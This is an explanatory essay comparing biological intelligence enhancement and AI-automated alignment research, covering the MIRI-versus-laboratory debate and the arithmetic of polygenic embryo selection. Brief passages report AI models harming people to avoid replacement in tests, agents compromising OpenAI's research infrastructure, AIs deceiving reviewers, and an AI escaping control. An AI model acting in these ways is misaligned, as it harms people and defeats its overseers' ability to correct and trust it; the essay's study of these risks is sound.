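# Biologically enhanced researchers and AI-assisted researchers as routes to faster alignment progress

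## What are the two routes?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whether or not they become safer. The two overlap, since a training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. People have proposed two ways to speed up alignment research. One is biological enhancement, which some writers call human intelligence amplification (HIA). It would raise human intelligence using genetic or cellular methods, drugs or implants, so that more capable people do the research. The other is to have AI systems assist alignment researchers and take over much of their work.

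Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes a 1965 description of such a machine by the statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

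Some people therefore think alignment research must speed up, because capabilities research may produce superintelligence before anyone knows how to meet Good's condition. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt 2025), by the enhancement advocate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, adds that building a safe superintelligence takes more knowledge than building an unsafe one. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. People trying to build powerful AI of any kind can also learn from repeated failures, whereas people trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt and would need to rely on theory and foresight instead of trial and error.

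The surgery comparison is only an analogy, and it depends mostly on the premise that there is a single attempt. If a superintelligence's faults appear earlier in weaker systems, where people can study and fix them, then experiments can replace much of the foresight that would otherwise be needed. This matters for the choice of route because enhanced people and AI systems would probably differ in how much they help with each.

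### Where each route would save time

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model sometimes gives answers that it internally represents as false. A project like this has roughly five stages:

1. **Choosing the question.** The team decides that this problem deserves six months and another one doesn't.
2. **Finding ideas.** Someone thinks of training a small classifier on the model's internal activity to pick out false answers.
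3. **Running experiments.** The team writes code, collects true and false statements, and trains and tests the classifier.
4. **Judging results.** The classifier scores well, but it may only have learned that the false statements were oddly worded.
5. **Getting the results adopted.** An AI company has to accept the cost of running the classifier on its own models.

Real projects loop back, of course. A bad result at stage four sends people to stage two, or makes them drop the question.

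In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen suggests, as a rule of thumb, that smarter people would speed up research most where very difficult ideas hold it back, and less where the obstacle is money, legwork or regulatory approval. By that rule, enhancement would mainly speed up the second stage. It would also speed up the first and fourth to the extent that good judgement rises with intelligence, but would do less for adoption. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to help relatively little with winning public and political support for regulating AI, because much of that work is patiently explaining things to people who are no smarter than before.

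AI systems contribute most directly to experiments, where much of the work is writing code and a failed run is usually obvious. They can also propose many ideas. It is less clear how much they can help with judging results, because a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, but there is no such check for whether a classifier detects falsehood or odd wording.

| Stage | Enhanced researchers | AI systems |
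|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Some gain, if judgement rises with intelligence | Little, unless people trust an AI's sense of what matters |
| Finding ideas | The main expected gain | Many candidates, which someone must then sort |
| Running experiments | Small gain; computing time and coding set the pace | The most direct gain |
| Judging results | Better detection of subtle mistakes | Large gain where a computer can check the answer, doubtful elsewhere |
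| Getting results adopted | Small gain | Small gain |

The stages of a project that stay slow limit how much the whole project can speed up. Suppose experiments take 60% of a project's time (an invented figure) and AI makes them ten times faster. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 of its former time, so it runs a little over twice as fast. Even instantaneous experiments would give a speed-up of only 1/0.4 = 2.5. The same arithmetic applies to enhanced researchers who think faster but wait just as long for computing time. However, this calculation understates the value of better choices. A person who sees that a question is hopeless saves all the time the project would have taken, and there may be ideas that a less able team would never have, however long it worked.

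### What an IQ score measures

Writers on enhancement usually state the gains in IQ points. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. If scores follow a normal curve, the share of people scoring x or higher is 1 − Φ((x − 100)/15), where Φ(z) is the proportion of the standard normal curve below z. By this formula, about 1 person in 44 scores at least 130, 1 in 740 at least 145, and 1 in 30,000 at least 160.

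Rarity increases much faster than the score, so a moderate rise in a group's average can produce many more people with very high scores. In a group of a thousand people with an average of 130 and the normal spread, about 23 would score 160 or more, whereas a thousand ordinary people would almost certainly include none.

"Strong" enhancement has two different meanings in this literature. *HIA and X-risk part 2* uses it to mean a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points, which would take an average person to a level reached by between 1 in 44 and about 1 in 2,300 people. Benson-Tilsen's earlier *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the goal at seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would score that high, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. The smaller gain is the usual meaning. It would produce more people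 with a kind of talent that already exists, while the larger one would produce people without precedent. Scores as high as 205 are also extrapolated, since test makers calibrate their tests on samples of a few thousand people.

IQ is a partial measure of intelligence even within the normal range. Benson-Tilsen counts creativity, wisdom, taste, philosophical ability and contributing well to a team as parts of intelligence in the broad sense, but not kindness, determination or conscientiousness, and concedes that IQ is "far from capturing everything" in it. Enhancement would probably raise IQ rather than these other traits, because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. This matters for research because choosing a good question takes taste, and getting a result adopted takes some political skill.

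### Tools, delegation and autonomy; embryos and adults

The AI route covers three ways of working. When using AI as a tool, a researcher asks a model to explain a paper or complete some code, and decides each step personally. With delegated tasks, the researcher hands over a defined job, such as building the classifier and testing it on 5,000 statements, and inspects the result. In autonomous research, AI agents receive a goal and choose the methods, run the experiments and interpret the results with little human help. When the goal is an alignment problem, this is called automated alignment research. The same model can be used in all three ways. They differ in how much work happens between human decisions, and so in how much a person has to judge at once.

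The main biological approaches are changes before birth and changes to adults. Technology for making changes before birth is called reprogenetics. It includes embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation choose among several embryos with the help of genetic predictions, and editing the DNA that a future child will carry. Its major drawback is the generational lag, the time between an enhanced child's conception and their first useful research, which would normally be two decades or more.

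Enhancing adults would avoid most of that wait. The *Overview* discusses editing genes in adult brain cells, signalling molecules that might restore childlike learning, electrodes that link brain regions or even two people's brains, and transplants of laboratory-grown neurons. Benson-Tilsen expects the successful approach to be changes made before birth. He guesses that adult gene editing could add, optimistically, at most two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 points), because learning windows have closed by adulthood, many genes are no longer active, and many cells would never receive the edit. Reaching that ceiling would still count as strong enhancement in the usual sense. He also gives a one-word "no" to large language models as a means of amplifying human thought.

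### Amplify people first, or build AI first?

The idea of amplifying intellect began with computers. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with a computer "clerk" that redraws the structure, looks up catalogue data and calculates when glare from a window will blind drivers. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained human, tools, language and methods. He thought innate intelligence was unlikely to be what limits a person's effectiveness, which is nearly the opposite of the premise behind biological enhancement. He planned to make the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones, so he recommended that the first prototype help people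 program computers.

Vinge turned this into a choice among four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, very close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He contrasted pure AI with what he called Intelligence Amplification, or IA, which he thought would be much easier because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. But his examples of IA were mostly networks and interfaces, such as mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments. Vinge would clearly have counted a researcher working with an AI assistant as IA, though that arrangement now belongs to the AI route. He had hoped to find that IA was clearly safer, but he couldn't. He wrote that it might create a sinister elite, and that humans have evolved a tendency toward deadly competition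 that a machine built from scratch might lack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favored the AI route in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He chose to work on "Friendly AI", then the usual term for aligned AI, mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time. He argued that biology was slow, that regulators might refuse human experiments, and that even geniuses need years to learn their field. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when building the aircraft from scratch would be easier. He was describing the extreme case of scanning a brain into a computer and then improving it, so the comparison has much less force against embryo selection, which only chooses among genetic variants that people already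 carry. Another of his objections applies directly to enhancement of 30 to 50 points: if a technique does not produce minds beyond the existing human range, the same effort might be better spent finding an extremely smart living person to work on the problem. He held these views tentatively, and said he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans arrived first.

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued for the biological route in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). He reasoned that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a friendly AI. Humans seem barely smart enough to build an unfriendly one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks needed the same level. So he suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay AI until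 they had grown up and become researchers. In *Modest Superintelligences* he imagined 100,000 clones of von Neumann-level ability, raised from birth to work together.

One commenter on the 2011 post replied that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a less able civilisation might still succeed, given time. Another objected that economic and political pressure would produce unfriendly AI within a few decades, too soon for a new generation to help. Wei Dai answered that friendly AI would probably also come too late, because it was harder to build, whereas the difficulty of making smarter people was not necessarily tied to the difficulty of AI. The logic is fair, but his plan still depended on a long delay that nobody knew how to bring about. A third commenter suggested letting AIs of about IQ 100 work on the theory of friendly AI before anyone built AIs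 of IQ 150, an early sketch of what is now automated alignment research.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, responded in 2013 that he thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the alignment problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and weren't racing against unfriendly AI. If they failed, he expected the reason to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140. He also worried that enhancement would spread widely and speed up science and the economy, and he leaned towards thinking that slower progress in both gave the world a better chance.

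The case for amplifying people first then largely dropped out of the discussion. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building friendly AI directly was part of the reason, though he says he has no direct evidence. Another participant remembers proposing that people fund enhancement and being told, wrongly, that MIRI was surely working on it already. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind, and tsvibt reports that he now regards enhancement as a main way out, or the main one, if people can first delay AI.

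## Why do MIRI and the AI laboratories favour different routes?

Yudkowsky's change of mind followed several reversals at MIRI. The institute now wants governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think smarter people, rather than today's researchers, should take on alignment. OpenAI, Anthropic and, with more reservations, Google DeepMind want AI systems to do a growing share of alignment research. Neither side claims to have solved alignment, and both think very powerful AI could be only years away.

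### From building AI to halting it

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then examined the assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

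From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it moved to "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and pursue goals. In 2017 it moved to more engineering-heavy research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

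MIRI turned to policy in 2023. Bourgon explains that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. It therefore prioritised policy and public communication over research, and sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described a halt lasting "a very long time", until the world finds some realistic way forward.

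MIRI was not confident that such policy efforts would work. Bourgon wrote that they seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan looked worse. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength and that technical work on safety standards would influence regulators more than philosophical arguments would.

Enhancement also appears only in Bourgon's footnotes. The third is the source of the often-repeated claim that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhancement to attempting alignment now. Bourgon attached it to a sentence about MIRI's continuing technical research, and wrote that people at MIRI had different levels of hope for that research. He added that Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should instead pursue enhancement "(e.g., via uploading)"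 and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. The footnote is therefore a colleague's report of their beliefs, and its only example of enhancement, scanning a brain to run it as software, isn't biological.

The update drew two good objections on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader thought serious enhancement was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. Another asked why people worried about AI shouldn't simply work on uploading, since any pause in AI development might be short and a field that started early would be ready to use it.

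### The case for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a fuller argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). By then the proposal was mainly biological. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* covers embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces, but not uploading. The argument runs roughly as follows:

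1. The builders of a superintelligence must succeed on the "first critical try", because failure would kill everyone.
2. Today's researchers can't do this, and can't reliably tell a real solution from a false one.
3. AI can't do it for them. An AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and people couldn't check its answer.
4. People somewhat smarter than the best living scientists might manage it, and would have ordinary human motives.
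5. They would need years or decades.

The conclusion is that governments should stop the race to superintelligence first, and that humanity should then invest in enhancement among other things.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement, supports the second premise by comparing alignment researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from thinking you know, but alchemists reliably believed they knew when they didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who are right when they expect an idea to work. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

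I think the alchemy comparison supports them less than it first appears to.

 

Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, so intelligence near the top of the human range did not protect him from error. Chemists with ordinary human brains ended alchemy by doing better experiments. Einstein is also a selected example, since many other confident theorists were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people more intelligent than Newton, but nobody has observed such people, so it is only a hope that they would be better calibrated.

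The third premise combines two claims. The first is that solving a problem that the best human researchers can't solve requires an AI smart enough to deceive them. The second is that checking the plans may not catch their flaws. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that developers who keep rejecting flawed plans may just end up with one that is too complicated for them to find its flaw.

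Suppose, for illustration, that an AI produces 100 proposals, of which one is sound. Reviewers recognise the sound one and reject 90% of the rest. About ten unsound proposals also pass, so an accepted proposal has roughly a 1 in 11 chance of being sound. A second group of equally good reviewers would cut those ten to about one, provided the two groups made independent mistakes. If they shared the same blind spots, all ten would pass again. Producing more proposals wouldn't make an accepted one more likely to be sound unless the reviewing also improved.

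The fourth premise requires a great deal of enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares describe people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, which they call modest. A gain of 30 to 50 IQ points would produce such researchers only if added to exceptional natural ability.

Their support for enhancement also has limits. In the supplement, they call it the most promising strategy they know of, among many possible ones, for the period after a shutdown, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They are not biotechnology experts, and mostly offer to put funders, scientists and policymakers in touch. They also invite people who dislike enhancement to support a shutdown anyway.

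Above all, Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement can't work during an AI race. They call it "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032", because even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment under such time pressure. The forum reader thought enhancement would come too late, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would unless AI development stops.

### The case for automating the work

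OpenAI made the first prominent plan of this kind. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step.

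Aligning that first researcher would take three kinds of work. AI systems would help people evaluate answers too difficult to judge unaided, and those judgements would provide a training signal. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem". MIRI holds nearly the opposite view, that alignment needs a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

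OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 but kept the idea. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had given both dates in a livestream the previous autumn. The 2028 date is for building the researcher, whereas the deadline set in 2023 was for solving the core of alignment.

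OpenAI reasons that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and that alignment may not keep pace. Pachocki (2026) goes further in *An Alien Mind*, where he says that people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise to new situations any time soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. This is fairly close to MIRI's second premise, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

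Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They want to give well-specified problems to AI so that people can spend more time on the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. After AI agents beat two human researchers on one well-specified problem, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggested that running many cheap experiments might make up for the agents' weak sense of which ideas are promising. The difficult part would then be evaluating the results.

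Frontier models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* presents automation as increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence directly, only to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. He reasons that people can read and understand such a model's work because it is in their own field, and that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

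Google DeepMind is more reserved about automating alignment research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) support it where feasible, but as a way to speed up that research, not as the primary aim. Their main plan is to use AI to help people supervise AI. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. They want methods that developers can apply quickly to current systems, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work, but recommend some slower research bets, including the agent foundations work that MIRI once prioritised.

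No laboratory has published the whole argument in one place, but a fair reconstruction is:

1. Powerful AI may arrive within years, and restraint by one company would not stop the others.
2. Human researchers working alone will not keep up.
3. Capabilities will rise gradually enough for people to find and fix faults in each generation before building the next.
4. An AI about as able as a good human researcher would be enough to make the necessary progress, and people could still check its work.

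The laboratories conclude that they should use each generation of AI to help align the next. They also have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it lets them keep building better models. Pachocki says that OpenAI focuses on self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, though it doesn't make the laboratories' premises false.

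### How hard is alignment?

Leike's inference assumes that humans can solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present-day humans could align superintelligence in the time available, so a machine of human ability gives them little comfort. Alignment might be too hard either because it needs more work than a few hundred people can do in a decade, or because it needs an insight that nobody alive could have or recognise. Human-level AI would help greatly with the first difficulty and much less with the second. In 2013 Muehlhauser guessed that very able people could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years, which suggests the difficulty is the amount of work. If so, many AIs working in parallel might shorten that time considerably.

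A third possibility, raised by one reader of Bourgon's update, is that the field may be working with the wrong concepts. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never reached the full theory, because they were committed to older notions of space and time. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them had similar assumptions. If the reader is right, a more varied group of researchers might help as much as a smarter one.

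The laboratories' best evidence comes from current models. Anthropic tests whether models acting as agents will harm people to reach a goal or avoid replacement, and Leike reports that fairly simple training data reduced this kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero. He concedes that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. Pachocki writes that rewarding good behaviour works well on average but can be brittle in situations that training didn't cover. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

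Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to seem helpful most of the time while people can still supervise it, so success with current models doesn't settle much. Evidence that fixes still work in much more capable models, in situations unlike those used in training, would count more against their view.

### Can people learn from failures?

Shah and colleagues rely on "approximate continuity", the expectation that general capabilities will not jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. If this holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of AI systems and correct mistaken assumptions.

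Yudkowsky and Soares object that good behaviour in one setting may not last in another. Their example is human ancestors, who seemed to care about eating healthily until their descendants, with the same appetites, invented Oreos. Likewise, an AI that has never had a real chance to escape human control has not shown what it would do with one. That chance could appear for the first time even if the AI's capabilities had risen smoothly.

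The speed of progress also matters. DeepMind's assumption concerns progress per unit of input, and Shah and colleagues allow that progress could become very fast in calendar time. Automating AI research could cause this, so the laboratories' plan could shorten the period in which people study each generation's faults. One commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its views, thought that MIRI's case against building superintelligence relied on very fast progress. Slower progress would strengthen the case for learning by trial and error.

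Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, takes a position between MIRI's and the laboratories'. He wants people to try extremely hard to use AI labour for safety, and thinks they have a real chance of safely automating alignment research if they can evaluate the work, prevent AI systems from secretly working against them, and devote enough resources to the effort.

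### How much time is there?

MIRI and the laboratories have fairly similar forecasts. In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll about how many years away artificial general intelligence was. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. DeepMind's researchers find 2030 plausible, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

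They differ more over whether governments can and should secure extra time. MIRI's route needs a long halt to AI development, which in 2024 MIRI itself considered unlikely. The laboratories have mostly planned for no halt, though their position has moved. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Pachocki now writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. A slowdown of months or a few years would help AI-assisted research, but a plan that relies on children enhanced before birth would need one of two decades or more.

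## What could embryo selection and editing achieve, and when?

In the United States, parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ. At best this adds a few points on average, far short of the 30 to 50 that count as strong enhancement. Some proposed methods could in theory reach that range, but they require solving open problems in biology, and the children would have to grow up before doing any research.

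### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

No single gene explains much of the ordinary variation in intelligence. Thousands of variants, places where one person's DNA commonly differs from another's, each make a tiny difference. A polygenic score adds these differences up:

1. Researchers collect DNA and cognitive test results from hundreds of thousands of people.
2. For each variant, they estimate how much the average result changes with each extra copy. A person can carry zero, one or two.
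3. They adjust the estimates, because people inherit neighbouring variants together and a simple sum would count some effects twice.
4. A clinic takes a few cells from each IVF embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA.
5. The laboratory multiplies each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies in the embryo and adds up the results. In symbols, the score is Σ bⱼxⱼ, where bⱼ is the effect of variant j and xⱼ is 0, 1 or 2.
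6. The clinic transfers the highest-scoring embryo first.

Individual genetic variants have small effects. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, estimates that a typical height variant changes height by 0.1 to 1 millimetre per copy. He adds that almost all the variants lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, so a genetic score can predict a trait without anyone knowing why.

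A polygenic score that predicts well among strangers may predict less well among embryos from one couple. Some parents with genes that helped them through school also give their children books and a quiet place to read. Among strangers, the score's predictions partly reflect these advantages at home. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so the score could only help distinguish them through the effects of their own DNA. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* explains that researchers can isolate much of that effect by comparing siblings, who differ through the random shuffling of their parents' genes.

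### How many IQ points would selection add?

The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = M × r × s

where M is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, r is the score's correlation with IQ among siblings, and s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. For ten embryos, M is 1.54. Siblings vary about half as much as the general population in terms of variance, so s is 15/√2, or about 10.6 points. With a cautious r of 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 points.

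The best current figure comes from Nucleus, a US start-up that sells the test. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes the company's model, which was presented in September 2026 and uses about 7 million variants. Nucleus reports that the model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families, using data from roughly 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. The square root of 0.19 is about 0.44, and putting that into the formula gives 7.2 points, the same as Nucleus's own estimate. The company also gives a figure of 14.3 points, which is the predicted difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. This isn't the gain from selection, because parents choosing at random would not usually get the worst one.

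In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical geneticist simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. The simulation assumed a score that explains 14% of the variation, which the geneticist considered the maximum possible for this kind of score. Nucleus reports 19%. The geneticist's limit may be too low, since brief cognitive tests are noisy and hide part of the genetic signal, or Nucleus's figure may be too high. Either way, the two estimates of the gain differ by only about a point, because the gain rises with the square root of the variation explained.

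Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2014 paper gave a higher estimate of 11.5 points. A blog post, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), reproduces their table, which came from a simulation of 10 million couples, and says they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings. Since 1.54 × 7.5 is 11.5, they were treating all of that variation as predictable from DNA. In the formula above, this corresponds to an r of 0.71, well beyond any existing score. Their estimate makes more sense as a rough limit for a near-perfect genetic predictor than as a forecast for a clinic. The paper's abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), predicts that the effects of ordinary selection over 50 years may be significant but are probably not drastic.

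| Embryos to choose from | Gain if r = 0.30 | Gain if r = 0.44 | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 24.3 |

Each extra embryo helps less than the one before. The hundredth has only a 1% chance of beating the previous 99, and if it does, the margin would usually be very small. On these figures, even choosing from a thousand embryos would not produce a gain of 30 points.

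Real patients also get much less than the table suggests. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016 and 2017, puts the typical number of embryos from IVF at about five, and the best of them may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using records from two groups of IVF patients, Branwen estimated realistic gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points, when the predicted gain from ten embryos with the best available score was 3 points. The predicted gain with the Nucleus model is 7.2 points, or 2.4 times as much. If losses are proportionally the same, patients like these would now gain roughly 0.9 to 1.6 points. Fertile couples willing to go through several rounds of egg collection would do better.

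The gain is also only an average. With r at 0.44, the top-ranked embryo of ten has roughly a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen sibling would have, compared with 50% by chance. So selection can raise the average while still being poor at identifying the smartest child.

If 10,000 couples of average IQ each had a child with the full 7.2-point gain, and the usual spread remained, about 59 of the children would score 145 or more, instead of about 14. Most of those 45 extra people would presumably choose careers other than alignment research.

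### What parents can buy in 2026

The first baby selected as an embryo using several polygenic scores at once was born in mid-2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. At least two companies now offer embryo screening that includes intelligence. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes Herasight, which screens embryos for disease risks, height, longevity and IQ. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* shows that it was still offering intelligence predictions in December 2026.

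The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic embryo screening, as Porneso reports. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising on behalf of US industry, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for several traits, including IQ. Nucleus plans to appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The ruling concerned the claim that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. That is much harder than achieving an average gain, so the ruling doesn't show that the average gain is zero.

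These bodies can advise clinics and embarrass a company, but they can't ban the service. According to the encyclopedia article *Nucleus Genomics*, the law in Britain and India forbids selecting embryos for certain characteristics, and the company limits some of its services there.

### Stronger methods

Egg collection is painful and yields only a few eggs at a time, so researchers hope to turn skin cells into stem cells, multiply them, and grow them into eggs. Parents could then choose among hundreds of embryos. Branwen thought this might add one or two standard deviations in practice, or 15 to 30 IQ points. On the Nucleus figure, 500 embryos would give about 14 points, so most of that range would need a better polygenic score.

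The difficulty is making eggs that can develop into healthy children. DNA in an egg or sperm carries chemical marks that help determine which genes switch on, and a healthy embryo needs the right pattern of marks. In the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls producing a cell with this pattern the main bottleneck for strong enhancement before birth. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University used a different technique to make human eggs, placing the nuclei of skin cells in donor eggs. Most stopped developing soon after fertilisation, and the few that continued had abnormal chromosomes.

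Iterated embryo selection would use the same technology repeatedly. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing it in its current form in 2009. A laboratory would pick the best embryos and turn their stem cells into new eggs and sperm. It would cross these to make new embryos and start again, without waiting for children to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom imagined each cycle's eggs and sperm maturing in six months or less. If each six-month round added 7.2 points, seven rounds would add about 50 points in three and a half years.

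Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up the available variation. The laboratory would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, or would have to use some of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants. Using many donors would make the children less closely related to the parents raising them. Branwen guessed that iterated selection was more than ten years away and might cost between $1 million and $100 million, though the cost of one improved line could be spread over many children.

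A related proposal, iterated meiotic selection, would do the selection without embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, shuffling paired chromosomes and halving their number. If researchers could induce it in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could select among the resulting cells, fuse the best and repeat. Benson-Tilsen estimates, "very roughly", that $100,000 and a few months would be enough to raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations. Nobody yet knows how to make human cells go through meiosis and then continue to grow in culture, which the method requires.

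Chromosome selection would produce a large gain in a single generation. An egg or sperm receives one chromosome from each of a parent's 23 pairs, roughly at random, so good and bad draws mostly cancel out. Choosing the higher-scoring chromosome from every pair would avoid this. The better of two chromosomes beats their average by about 0.56 standard deviations, and there are 46 choices across both parents. If all chromosomes mattered equally, the resulting embryo would score 46 × 0.56 / √(46/2), or about 5.4, sibling standard deviations above average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten ordinary embryos. With r at 0.44, the gain would be 5.4 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 25 points.

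That is close to strong enhancement, and it needs no new discoveries about intelligence. But reading the DNA of an egg or sperm normally destroys the cell, and there is no established way to assemble a chosen set of chromosomes in a human cell. Branwen called the method a theoretical possibility. In 2026 its supporters were still looking for people to do basic research on sorting and moving individual chromosomes.

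Multiplex editing would change many variants directly. According to *Embryo Editing*, another of Branwen's analyses, it has a practical advantage over selection because a clinic can edit just the embryo it plans to transfer and, if that embryo fails, edit the next one for a similar gain. Edits could also add useful variants that neither parent carries.

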